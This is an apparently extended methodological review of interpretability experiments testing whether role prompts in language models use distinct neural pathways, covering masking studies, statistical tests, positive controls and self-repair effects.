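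Masks that overlap this much could still contain task-specific components, so Li and Subramani also masked the shared and exclusive components separately. For this they used stricter masks, containing only components that ranked in the top 10 per cent on every question. For most tasks, masking the exclusive components harmed the other tasks about as much as the task itself, which makes it unlikely that these tasks had separate pathways within the overlapping masks. The exception was addition, where masking the exclusive components removed 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks.

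They could not repeat this with single neurons because almost no neuron ranked in the top 10 per cent on every question. Even the ordinary neuron masks covered only about 4 per cent of the neurons selected for a typical question, compared with around 80 to 90 per cent for components. A neuron mask can be very specific to a task and still leave out most of the neurons that matter to a particular question. A small interaction between the neuron masks for two role prompts could therefore be due to the neurons that the masks leave out.

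Not every neuron mask worked, either. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, and zeroing that task's neuron mask did not change accuracy. The masks also depended heavily on the scoring method. Two component masks for the same task, made with different scoring methods, had an overlap of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 for masks of different tasks made with one method. A comparison between a student mask and a resident mask is therefore sound only if both were made with the same method.

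All the models in this study had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and none of the tasks required several steps of reasoning or a long answer.

### Forty-six tasks in larger models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger version of the test. The researchers used six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, including the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 from the medical role study. The 46 tasks cover language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. These four domains correspond to separate networks in the human brain, and the researchers wanted to know whether language models also process them separately.

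Each task consists of pairs of problems that differ slightly and have different answers, such as 132 − 129 and 130 − 129. Han and colleagues used the difference between each MLP neuron's activations on the two problems, at the last token of the prompt, to compute an attribution score for that neuron. The mask for a task is the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest scores, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They then applied each mask to the other 45 tasks, replacing the masked neurons' activations with their values on the other problem in the pair being tested, rather than with zeros.

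Masks from the same domain lowered accuracy by 25.9 per cent on average, and masks from other domains lowered it by 2.5 per cent. The masks overlapped by an average of 12.9 per cent within domains and 3.0 per cent between them. These averages exclude each task's own mask, so the within-domain figures show how well a mask transfers to another task in the same domain.

Han and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether this pattern could be due to chance. They could not treat the 2,070 combinations of mask and task as independent, because each task appears in 90 of them. Instead, they shuffled the domain labels among the tasks 10,000 times and recomputed the difference between within-domain and cross-domain drops each time. In all six models, the difference was far larger with the true labels than with shuffled ones (p < 0.0001).

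The evidence is weaker for social reasoning. Masks from social tasks lowered accuracy by 7.9 per cent on other social tasks and 2.0 per cent on non-social tasks, while masks from non-social tasks lowered accuracy on social tasks by 3.7 per cent. The 7.9 per cent drop was not significantly larger than either of the other two in the permutation test (p = 0.07 and 0.15). For language, the corresponding drops were 20.4, 0.5 and 0.4 per cent, and the differences were clearly significant.

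Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, which could produce overlapping masks without any shared reasoning. To test this, Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million parameters that can do most of the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning tasks. GPT-2's masks separated language tasks from reasoning tasks, but when the language tasks were left out, the difference between within-domain and cross-domain overlap nearly disappeared (p = 0.05). If shared vocabulary alone explained the separation in the larger models, GPT-2 should have shown more separation than it did.

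GPT-2 is an imperfect control because such a weak model may also be worse at distinguishing the meanings of the words. It mostly gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, so attribution scores based on the difference between the two could be largely noise. Comparing neuron overlap directly with the similarity of the prompts' text is more convincing. Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by prompt similarity and measured how well the groups matched the four domains, on an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The best measure of text similarity scored 0.39, while neuron overlap scored 0.78.

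Some of their additional tests are relevant to designing a role study. In Qwen2.5-32B, masking 0.1 per cent of neurons lowered accuracy by 18.3 per cent when the mask came from the same domain and by about 2 per cent when it came from a different one. With masks of 5 per cent, the share that Liang and colleagues masked in each selected layer, the drops were 43.0 and 16.6 per cent. The larger masks widened the gap, but a mask from a different domain did more than a third as much damage as one from the same domain. The overlap between domains also rose from 3.0 to 10.2 per cent, as the larger masks included more neurons that many tasks use.

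The replacement value had an even larger effect. In the same model, masks from formal reasoning lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.9 per cent when the masked neurons took their values from the alternative problem, but by only 6.2 per cent when they were set to zero. On tasks outside the domain, the average drops were 2.7 and 0.7 per cent respectively. For social reasoning, setting the neurons to zero lowered accuracy by 1.5 per cent within the domain and 0.6 per cent outside it. If zeroing the neurons in small masks barely separates social reasoning from arithmetic and grammar, it could easily miss a difference between two medical roles.

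### From tasks to prompts

Neither study of tasks shows that two prompts can make a model process the same question through different pathways. Addition and science questions require different knowledge and different answers, so a model has to process them differently at some point. An exam question requires the same fact and the same answer letter whether it follows a medical student prompt or a resident prompt. The role could change how the model reaches the answer, but the task doesn't require it to.

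The scores also measure different things. Li and Subramani, and Han and colleagues, selected units by comparing problems with different answers, so their masks contain units that help determine the answer. Comparing a role prompt with a neutral prompt keeps the problem the same, and usually the answer too, so the resulting masks might not contain such units.

If anything, these studies suggest that role prompts should produce similar masks. Han and colleagues found that arithmetic problems in different formats, such as "132 − 129" and a similar problem in words, draw on many of the same neurons. In Li and Subramani's study, the only neuron masks that overlapped much came from two halves of one exam. Feldhus and colleagues used two prompts that asked for judgements of the same examples in different formats. The circuits shared a substantial core even though the model had to produce different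 words. There is even less reason to expect different masks from two role prompts that ask for the same letter. This is an extrapolation, though, since none of these experiments compared roles.

In a role study, differences between tasks are most useful as a positive control. Before interpreting an interaction near 0, a researcher could run the same procedure on medical questions and arithmetic problems, with the same model, mask size and replacement value. If the procedure can't separate those tasks, it can't be expected to separate a student role from a resident role.

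Success on such an easy comparison still wouldn't show that the procedure can detect small differences. A harder control would keep the medical questions and change only the instruction, for example asking for the correct option under one prompt and an incorrect option under the other. Both tasks require the same medical knowledge but use it differently. If the procedure detects that change and still gives an interaction near 0 for the two roles, with masks that differ substantially, the negative result would be much more convincing.

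## When do equal accuracy drops count as evidence of a shared pathway?

On MedQA, masking lowered Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy by 6.0 points under the medical student prompt, 5.1 under the resident prompt and 4.6 under a "China doctor" prompt. Liang and colleagues found no significant difference between the roles (p > 0.05) and took this to mean that masking affects every role alike. But a non-significant difference is not evidence of equality. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true gap is zero. A high p-value means the data are compatible with no gap, but they may be just as compatible with a large one.

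### McNemar's test on 1,273 questions

Both roles take the same exam, so every question gives a pair of results. McNemar's test ignores the questions that the model gets right under both roles or wrong under both. Let $b$ be the number it gets right only under role B and $c$ the number it gets right only under role A. If neither role is better, each of these $b + c$ questions is like a coin toss, and

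$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

approximately follows a standard normal distribution. A value beyond ±1.96 gives p < 0.05.

The gap between the largest and smallest drop above is 1.4 points, or 18 of the 1,273 questions. If the two roles had the same accuracy before masking, their masked scores also differ by 18 questions. The p-value then depends on $b + c$, the number of questions answered correctly under one role but not the other, which Liang and colleagues don't report. If that number were 128, about 10 per cent of the questions, they would split 73 to 55, which gives $z = 1.59$ and p = 0.11.

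The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap is more informative. With $n$ for the number of questions, it is

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{(b+c) - (b-c)^2/n}}{n},$$

which runs from −0.3 to 3.2 points. A true gap of 2.8 points would fit these data exactly as well as no gap at all. At the upper end of the interval, one role could lose 6.9 points and the other 3.7, which nobody would call equal.

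An exam of this length also has little power to detect such gaps. Under the same assumption, a true gap of 1.4 points would produce a significant result only about 36 per cent of the time. The gap would have to reach 2.5 points, nearly half the total drop, to be detected 80 per cent of the time. Correcting for multiple comparisons, as Liang and colleagues did when they compared the roles' unmasked accuracy, reduces false positives but lowers power further.

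The result depends heavily on the assumed 10 per cent. If the roles differed on only 52 questions, split 35 to 17, p would be 0.013. Without any correction, a gap of 18 questions is non-significant only if the roles differ on at least 86 questions, or 7 per cent of the exam. A high p-value here would therefore imply that many individual answers differ between the roles, even though the totals are close.

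The p-value of 0.317 for swapping the student and resident masks is ambiguous in the same way. It corresponds to $z = 1$ in the formula above, or $(b-c)^2 = b+c$, which holds if one answer changed or if 100 changed and split 55 to 45. In the first case, the two masks were probably almost identical. In the second, the swap affected many answers, but the gains and losses nearly balanced. Reporting $b$ and $c$ would distinguish these cases.

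### Comparing two drops takes four accuracies

McNemar's test compares two sets of answers, but an accuracy drop is already a difference between two sets. Comparing the student's drop with the resident's therefore requires four sets, because each role answers with and without its mask. Liang and colleagues don't say which answers they compared. If they used only the masked answers, the test didn't account for any difference between the roles before masking.

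Differences in unmasked accuracy between prompts can be as large as the gap between the accuracy drops being compared. Without any mask, Qwen2.5-72B answered 72.3 per cent of MedQA correctly when prompted as a medical student and 70.5 per cent when prompted as a China doctor. If masking brought both down to 66 per cent, the drops would be 6.3 and 4.5 points, but a test comparing only the masked answers would find no difference.

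An interaction test uses all four sets. (In the cross-prompt design the unmasked accuracies cancel out, but here each role has only its own mask, so they don't.) Let $y_i$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly and 0 if not. For roles A and B,

$$d_i = \left(y_i^{A} - y_i^{A,\text{mask}}\right) - \left(y_i^{B} - y_i^{B,\text{mask}}\right).$$

The average of $d_i$ over the exam is the gap between the two drops, and its standard error is the standard deviation of $d_i$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Suppose $d_i$ is 1 on 100 questions, −1 on 82 and 0 on the rest. The gap is again 18 questions, or 1.4 points, but the interval runs from −0.7 to 3.5 points and p is 0.18. The interval is wider than before because these invented figures contain more disagreement, which is often the case with four sets of answers.

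These intervals reflect only the variation from the choice of exam questions. The model always picks its most probable token in this study, so repeating a run gives the same answers, but another set of questions would give a somewhat different gap. Another wording of the student prompt might also change the gap. With only one wording per role, a researcher can't tell whether a difference comes from the role or the wording.

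### Testing for equality

An equivalence test assumes at the start that the accuracy drops differ by a meaningful amount, rather than that they are equal. The drops count as equivalent only if the data rule out a difference that large.

1. Before running the experiment, choose a margin $\delta$, the largest gap that would still count as practically equal.
2. Test whether the data rule out a gap of $+\delta$ or more, at the 5 per cent level.
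3. Test in the same way whether they rule out a gap of $-\delta$ or less.
4. Call the drops equivalent only if both tests succeed.

Steps 2 and 3 are equivalent to checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. The level is 90 per cent because each test leaves out 5 per cent at one end.

In the invented interaction example, this interval runs from −0.3 to 3.2 points. The test fails with a margin of 1 point and would succeed only with a margin above 3.2 points, about 60 per cent of the average drop. The data show neither a difference nor equality, so the right conclusion would be that the exam was too short.

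The equivalence margin should depend on how much of the drop is specific to the selected units. If masking them lowers accuracy by 5 points and matched random masks lower it by 3, only 2 points are specific to the selected units, and even a 1-point margin would allow half of that to differ between roles. It is also reasonable to base the margin on how much the drop differs between two wordings of the *same* role. The margin should be chosen before seeing the results, since a wide enough margin makes any two drops count as equivalent.

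If the true gap is zero, the number of questions needed for an 80 per cent chance of passing is roughly

$$n = s^2\left(\frac{2.93}{\delta}\right)^2,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of $d_i$. In the example $s$ is 0.38, so a margin of 1 point (0.01) requires about 12,000 questions. A margin of 2 points requires about 3,100. Liang and colleagues' three exams have 6,539 questions altogether, so a pooled test could have supported a claim of equality to within 2 points, though not to within 1.

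### Models with a known circuit

Accuracy drops may pass an equivalence test only because the mask misses whatever differs between the prompts. A role study therefore still needs a positive control, a case where the right answer is known.

Nobody knows the true circuit for medical questions in Qwen2.5, so one option is to build models whose circuits are known. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 such models, all small transformers. Most of them start from a short program, for example one that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. A compiler called Tracr turns the program into a transformer, but its weights are unnatural and mostly zero. Gupta and colleagues therefore train a new transformer to do the same computation. During training they repeatedly copy a component's activation from one input into a run on another. The transformer is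 trained so that its output changes as the program's would if the component corresponds to a step of the program, and stays the same if it doesn't.

Masking should show that only the circuit's components matter. Gupta and colleagues found this when they used averages as the replacement value, but when they used zeros, components outside the circuit also had effects. They acknowledge that their circuits may not be entirely true, but also note that zero ablation has a poor reputation. The effects may be because the training method allows a component outside the circuit to add the same constant to the output for every input, and zeroing removes that constant. Liang and colleagues' use of zeros could therefore fail this control.

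Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found a more serious problem with zeros on the same models. They took a known circuit, made altered versions of the same size, and scored each by how closely it matched the full model's output when they replaced everything outside it. In 72 per cent of one task's comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one, using zeros gave the better score to the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well. With values from other inputs this happened in 1 per cent of comparisons, and with averages it never happened. The test favours values from other inputs, because Geng and colleagues also used them to decide which circuit was better. But the circuits wrongly scored as better under zeros matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average, and that gap is too large for this bias alone to explain.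 A role mask replaces far fewer units, so the distortion should be smaller.

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained 30 more candidates for the collection and kept the 8 that passed their check. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* labels 163 components in 84 of the original models by function, such as combining two earlier results. All these models are tiny, and Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

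InterpBench models are also poorly suited to a role study because each one runs a single algorithm, so no pair of prompts can send it down two different pathways. Their known circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, not single neurons. A suitable control would be a model trained on two programs, with a marker at the start of the input that selects which one to run. The researcher would then know which components each "prompt" uses and could check whether masking separates them. Gupta and colleagues suggest models with many circuits as future work.

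The alternative is to stay with full-size models and use prompts that demonstrably change the model's behavior. The circuit is then no longer known for certain, but the control is much closer to the medical role test.

### Expert and non-expert prompts with a way to abstain

Medical exams force the model to choose an answer. In *Role-Sensitive Neurons*, Huang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) let it decline by adding a fifth option, "I am not sure", to every question in MMLU. A line after the options described the model as either an honest expert or an honest non-expert in the question's subject. The two versions of this line differ by little more than the word "non", so prompt length is not a concern.

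The roles had a huge effect on how often the models abstained.

| | Role | Correct, % of all questions | Abstained, % | Correct, % of answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Non-expert | 38.7 | 44.8 | 69.3 |
| | Expert | 63.0 | 6.9 | 67.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Non-expert | 21.2 | 72.7 | 76.5 |
| | Expert | 50.1 | 24.7 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Non-expert | 52.5 | 29.9 | 74.9 |
| | Expert | 63.4 | 14.3 | 73.9 |

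Huang and colleagues conclude that the expert role makes the model more likely to use knowledge it already has, rather than adding any. The Llama3 results fit this well. With the expert prompt, the model answered a further 37.9 per cent of questions, and the share of all questions it answered correctly rose by 24.4 points. About 64 per cent of the extra answers were therefore right, far more than guessing would achieve. In Mistral, however, accuracy on answered questions fell by nearly 12 points, so the extra answers were less accurate than the ones it already gave.

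To find the units responsible, they took the questions on which the two prompts led to different choices and averaged the difference between the expert and non-expert hidden states at the last prompt token. In each layer they kept the 0.5 per cent of hidden-state coordinates with the largest average difference, about 20 of Llama3's 4,096. The hidden states differed most in layers 11 to 19, so most of their experiments use only those layers.

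The first test used steering. Adding four times the average difference to the selected coordinates cut the non-expert's abstentions from 44.8 to 3.7 per cent and raised its accuracy to 63.2 per cent, the expert's level. Subtracting three times the difference raised abstentions to 65.1 per cent. Adding a random vector to an equally small number of coordinates had little effect, with abstentions at 43.4 per cent.

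They then ran a masking test of two role prompts, zeroing the selected coordinates in Llama3 both with and without the fifth option.

| | Accuracy with "not sure" option | Abstained | Accuracy without the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert, no mask | 38.65 | 44.77 | 62.80 |
| Non-expert, middle layers masked | 49.36 | 23.25 | 60.39 |
| Non-expert, all layers masked | 39.10 | 14.23 | 47.32 |
| Expert, no mask | 63.01 | 6.87 | 65.80 |
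| Expert, middle layers masked | 63.04 | 4.02 | 65.27 |
| Expert, all layers masked | 43.44 | 5.97 | 47.88 |

On the ordinary exam, the middle-layer mask lowers the non-expert's accuracy by 2.4 points and the expert's by 0.5. This 1.9-point gap is about as large as the gap between medical roles, and a researcher who saw only these results might report two similar small drops. With the fifth option, the same mask raises the non-expert's accuracy by 10.7 points and leaves the expert's unchanged. The two tests use the same model, roles and masked coordinates, and differ only in the set of permitted answers.

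Liang and colleagues concluded that role prompts mainly change a model's linguistic style and don't give it a distinct way of reasoning. The results for the expert and non-expert prompts support this only in part. When the model has to choose a letter, it scores only 3 points lower with the non-expert prompt than with the expert prompt, so the role leaves most of its knowledge intact. But whether to answer is also a decision, and an important one in medicine, so a role prompt that raises abstention from 7 to 45 per cent changes more than linguistic style. Liang and colleagues couldn't have seen this effect because their exams had no option to abstain.

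"Expert" and "non-expert" are further apart than "student" and "resident", and telling a model that it is an honest non-expert comes close to asking it to admit ignorance. But milder labels also had an effect. On school science questions with the same fifth option, Llama3 abstained 28.8 per cent of the time as a "student" and 3.2 per cent as an "expert". Nobody has yet tried the fifth option with Liang and colleagues' medical roles.

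Zeroing the selected coordinates in the middle layers cut the non-expert's abstentions from 45 to 23 per cent, but Huang and colleagues report no random control for zeroing. They report one only for steering, which adds a vector rather than removing coordinates. General damage to the model may well reduce abstention. When they zeroed the selected coordinates in every layer, abstentions fell further, to 14 per cent, but accuracy on the ordinary exam also fell by 15 points. Zeroing random coordinates in the middle layers would show how much of the fall to 23 per cent is specific to the selected ones. Huang and colleagues also chose the coordinates using MMLU questions and don't mention setting any questions aside for the masking test.

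The higher accuracy isn't much of an improvement either. With the middle layers masked, the non-expert's correct answers rose by 10.7 points and its wrong answers by 10.8, from 16.6 to 27.4 per cent of all questions. Accuracy went up only because "I am not sure" is scored the same as a wrong answer. About half of the extra answers were right, compared with 64 per cent of the extra answers the expert prompt produced, so the mask did not simply turn a non-expert into an expert.

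The large interaction also does not prove that the roles use distinct pathways. The mask removed similar proportions of abstentions under the two prompts, 48 per cent of the non-expert's and 41 per cent of the expert's. The difference in percentage points is large because the non-expert had far more abstentions to lose. A single mechanism for abstaining could explain all of these results if both prompts use the same units but the units carry different values under each.

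This pair of prompts would make a good positive control for a medical role study once somebody has run the random masks. The prompts differ only in a role line, and that difference has a large effect on behaviour when the fifth option is available.

### Roles in emergency and primary care

Exam questions may also be the wrong way to measure the effects of a medical role. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested roles on triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Five medical language models were given patient descriptions and had to recommend staying home, routine care or emergency care. The descriptions came from 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke and 201 people with routine complaints. The role was a single sentence stating that the model was an emergency physician or an emergency nurse.

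These roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 points in the emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 points in the routine cases, compared with no role. Averaged over both kinds of case, the effects largely cancelled and left a modest gain. The average must give the two kinds similar weight, because the emergency cases outnumber the routine ones seven to one. The loss is less certain than the gain, since there were only 201 routine cases and a 10-point drop is about 20 patients.

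The medical roles also made the models choose "emergency" more often overall, by up to 21 percentage points in one model. That alone would raise accuracy on patients who need emergency care and lower it on those who don't. As with the abstention result, the role may change the model's decision threshold without changing its knowledge of strokes.

Abdullahi and colleagues didn't mask anything, so their results don't show which units are involved. But their work suggests a second control that is closer to clinical work, a masking test on triage cases with and without the emergency role. It also shows why researchers should report easy and urgent cases separately. If a mask lowered the physician role's accuracy by 10 points on emergencies and raised it by 10 on routine cases, the average would suggest that the mask had no effect.

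The content of a role poorly predicts its effect. In one model, a "cautious" emergency physician chose "emergency" in 72 per cent of cases and a "bold" one in 69 per cent. In another, the bold physician chose it more often, in 87 per cent of cases against 85 for the cautious one. A researcher who predicts only that cautious roles increase "emergency" choices could miss real differences in the opposite direction.

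### What to record besides accuracy

The most useful addition is the answer margin, the right letter's lead over the highest-scoring wrong letter. Every question has a margin, so a paired test can use all 1,273 questions instead of only the hundred or so where an answer changed between right and wrong. The interaction score is calculated the same way, with margins in place of the zeros and ones. Margins should supplement accuracy rather than replace it, because a real difference in margins can still be too small to affect any decision.

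If the exam allows abstention, researchers should report correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, along with how many questions move between these categories. When Huang and colleagues steered the non-expert, 19.8 per cent of all questions went from abstention to a correct answer, 13.2 per cent went from abstention to a wrong one, and only 1.8 per cent went from correct to wrong. A single accuracy figure would have shown only a gain of 24.6 points.

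Calibration measures how closely the model's confidence matches how often it is correct. The usual method groups answers by the probability the model gave them, takes the gap between average probability and share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Roles can change calibration while barely changing accuracy. On college medicine questions, Llama3 scored 69.9 per cent as a non-expert and 69.4 per cent as an expert, but its average probability for the chosen answer rose from 68.1 to 71.3 per cent. In Abdullahi and colleagues' emergency cases, the medical roles reduced the calibration error by about 20 points, but in routine cases they increased it.

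A researcher who reads the probabilities of the four answer letters should also compare them with the written replies. Abdullahi and colleagues checked how often the most probable letter matched the one the model wrote. In routine cases, medical roles reduced this agreement by about 20 points in some of the smaller models. A role could affect the answer while the model is writing its reply but leave the initial probabilities nearly unchanged, so a test based only on those probabilities would miss the effect.

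Two masks can also cause equal drops in accuracy by making the model miss entirely different questions. A drop of 5 points on MedQA is about 64 questions. If the student and resident masks turn the same 64 answers from right to wrong, that is much better evidence of a shared pathway than equal totals alone.

Any two masks will flip some of the same answers from correct to incorrect. If the model answers 900 questions correctly without a mask and each mask independently flips 64 of them, the two sets would share about 5 questions. Two random masks will probably share more than that, because questions the model answers correctly by a small margin flip most easily under either mask. The observed overlap should therefore be compared with the overlap between random masks of similar strength, and with the overlap between masks for two wordings of the same role.

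Each extra outcome is another chance to find a difference by luck. Seven roles make 21 pairs, and testing each pair on five outcomes gives 105 comparisons. About five of these would be significant at the 5 per cent level even if the roles were identical. Researchers should choose one main outcome, and its equivalence margin, before they mask any neurons.

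## Can backup routes and shared units mislead the test?

Even a careful masking study can mislead in two ways. Masking a real pathway may leave accuracy unchanged because other units compensate. Masking units unrelated to medicine may lower accuracy because later layers need them for almost any text, as with massive activations and keystone neurons. Testing the same mask on an unrelated task usually exposes the second error. The first is harder to notice because the result looks the same as if there were no pathway.

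### Heads that compensate for missing heads

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues found the first known example in GPT-2 small, while studying how it completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, called name movers, help write "Mary" to the output. When the researchers ablated those three, the model still predicted "Mary", because eight other heads, called backup name movers, increased their contribution.

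Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backups compensate for missing name movers. Removing the name movers reduced Mary's lead over John from 2.57 logits to 2.29, a drop of only 11 per cent, while the backups' direct contribution to the lead rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Gong and colleagues then removed the name movers again, but froze the backups' outputs at their values in the intact model. This lowered the lead by a further 0.57 logits. Without the backups' response, removing the name movers would therefore have lowered the lead by about 0.85 logits, about three times the drop seen in the ordinary ablation.

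McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, described similar compensation between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. Their toy model shows why an ablation without effect is ambiguous. A component normally passes on a value $u$, so $x = u$, and the output is

$$y = x + f(x, u).$$

Ablation sets the component's output $x$ to 0. If $f$ always equals $-x$, later parts cancel the component's output, and $y$ is 0 with or without ablation. If $f$ is 0 in the intact model but becomes $u$ when $x$ is missing, $y$ is $u$ with or without ablation. The ablation effect is zero in both cases, even though the component contributes nothing to $y$ in the first and supplies all of it in the second.

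Self-repair also occurs on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it in many later layers of several models, though it was imperfect and varied a lot between heads. Some of it comes from heads that oppose the answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the scores of names the model is about to predict. Without the name movers, these two heads have less to suppress, and their weaker opposition accounts for 39 per cent of the self-repair in the name task.

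Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like a backup switching on is really opposition letting up. They varied the signal in the core neurons, the one or two that carry most of the true-or-false verdict, from a neuron's own value ($\lambda = +1$) to its value on the opposite statement ($\lambda = -1$), and measured how much each later component $r$ supported the verdict:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

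Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 followed such a line with a slope clearly different from zero. For 52 of them the slope was negative, so these components support the verdict more, or oppose it less, as the core's signal weakens. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the results at two values in between fairly well.

Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads as dormant, but their combined contribution of 0.57 logits in the intact model suggests that at least some were already active, which fits Ahmad and colleagues' account better. A backup that switches on at some threshold would put a bend in the dose-response curve, but compensation in proportion to the damage starts with the first masked unit and flattens the whole curve, so the curve's shape doesn't reveal it.

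The size of self-repair in other tasks is unclear. Gong and colleagues scored heads in 12 further cases by how much their ablation effect grew after the main heads were removed, and compared the scores with directly measured repair. The scores and measured repair agreed in direction in 11 cases, but their average rank correlation was only 0.12. Liang and colleagues did not test for compensation in the role study, so some of the similarity between the small drops they measured could come from later layers compensating for the damage.

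### Two units, three arrangements

Suppose two units, $a$ and $b$, both have activation 1 when a question describes a certain disease, and the right letter's lead is

$$F = 3\min(1, a + b) - 1.$$

The lead is 2 with both units intact. Masking either $a$ or $b$ alone leaves it at 2. Masking both lowers it to −1, and the model gives a wrong answer. A researcher who masked the units one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

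Two other arrangements give the same lead in the intact model. In a chain, both units have to work, so $F = 3ab - 1$. In a sum, each unit contributes half, so $F = 1.5(a + b) - 1$. The surplus in the table is the loss from masking both units minus the sum of the losses from masking each one alone.

| | Lead lost by masking one unit | Lead lost by masking both | Surplus | Lead regained by restoring one after masking both |
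|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Chain | 3 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

A unit is necessary if the model can't answer correctly without it, and sufficient if the model can answer correctly when all the other units under study are masked. In the backup arrangement, each unit is sufficient but neither is necessary, so masking one unit at a time misses the backup. In the chain, each unit is necessary but neither is sufficient, so restoring one unit at a time misses the chain.

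With one unit masked, the correct answer's lead is 2 in the backup case and 0.5 in the sum case. The model answers correctly in both, so accuracy can't distinguish them.

Selection can also miss backups entirely. In the example, $a + b$ is 2, well past the point where the minimum stops rising, so both gradients, and therefore both attribution scores, are 0. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as an irrelevant unit. In the name task, the best score based on the intact model found the eight backups with an AUROC of 0.67, while a score based on how much each head's effect grew after the name movers were removed reached 0.94.

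Now suppose the student prompt activates only $a$, while the resident prompt activates both $a$ and a backup unit. Masking $a$ makes the model fail under the student prompt but not under the resident prompt, while masking both units makes it fail under both prompts. The first result looks like evidence of separate pathways and the second like evidence of a shared one, but the pathways partly overlap.

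### From Scar to Simba with twelve neurons

In a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", and removing 18 neurons changed the answer to "Simba". Yavuz investigated how many neurons such a change takes, using three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and 20 questions that require two facts. For example, to answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model must get from the film to Simba (the bridge) and from Simba to Scar (the answer).

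For each question that a model answered correctly by a clear enough margin, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and overwrote them at the last token with their values from the first half of the problem ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). Yavuz counted the answer as flipped if the model then ranked the bridge above the answer. Yavuz also overwrote every subset of the 12 and looked for pairs that shared no neurons but each flipped the answer.

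| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers flipped by 12 selected neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Answers flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that flipped an answer, range across questions | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Flipped questions with two disjoint subsets that each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

These 12 neurons were sensitive to content, unlike the twelve from the capital-city experiment, and they had little effect on other questions. But values from an unrelated two-step question also cut the lead by about 85 to 92 per cent of its original size, compared with 152 to 189 per cent for values from the matching first step. Roughly half of the effect therefore came from general disruption of the answer rather than from the bridge.

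The disjoint subsets suggest that the neurons' effects roughly add up, rather than that the subsets act as backup pathways. "Sufficient" here means that overwriting a subset is enough to *change* the answer, not that the subset is enough to produce it. If two subsets were backups for "Scar", overwriting one would tend to leave "Scar" in place. The effect of overwriting a subset was close to a scaled-down sum of its neurons' separate effects, so any subset that removed enough of the lead could flip the answer.

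If the neurons' effects added up exactly, two disjoint subsets could both flip an answer only when all 12 neurons together removed more than twice the lead. Together they typically removed 1.5 times the lead in Qwen and 1.8 to 1.9 times in the other two models, which probably explains why Qwen had the fewest disjoint pairs. Disjoint pairs were also more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a lead below 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead, although Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the data.

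This makes "the pathway" a misleading phrase, because it suggests one definite list of units. The answer to the *Lion King* question depends on many neurons, each to some degree, and which of them must be overwritten to change it depends on the size of the lead. A student mask and a resident mask could therefore share no units and still be two samples from the same large set, so low mask overlap is weak evidence of different pathways. Swapping the masks would help, because if they do come from the same set, each should do similar damage under both prompts.

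The study used at most 11 questions per model and only one random control per question. Yavuz favoured neurons with strong individual effects, which could exclude neurons that matter only in combination. The evidence for the disjoint subsets also comes only from the lead, because Yavuz did not check what the model wrote after each subset was overwritten.

### The same argument about brain damage

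Neuropsychologists faced the same problem when studying brain lesions. In 1930 Karl Lashley reported that rats lost the ability to tell bright from dark only after damage to one area of the cortex, but had trouble running a complex maze after damage to any part of it, if the damage covered more than 15 per cent of the cortex. Hans-Lukas Teuber suggested in 1955 that a large lesion might have both a specific effect, which depends on its location, and a general effect, which depends on its size. In a masking test, a matched random mask measures the general effect.

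Teuber also saw that one selective deficit proves little, because the impaired task may simply be harder. He wanted a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs task A and spares task B, and another lesion does the reverse. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) gives the example of two patients with damaged memory. HM could repeat six digits but could not form new long-term memories. KF could recall only the first of two digits but formed long-term memories normally. The leading theory held that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory, which should have made KF's combination of symptoms impossible.

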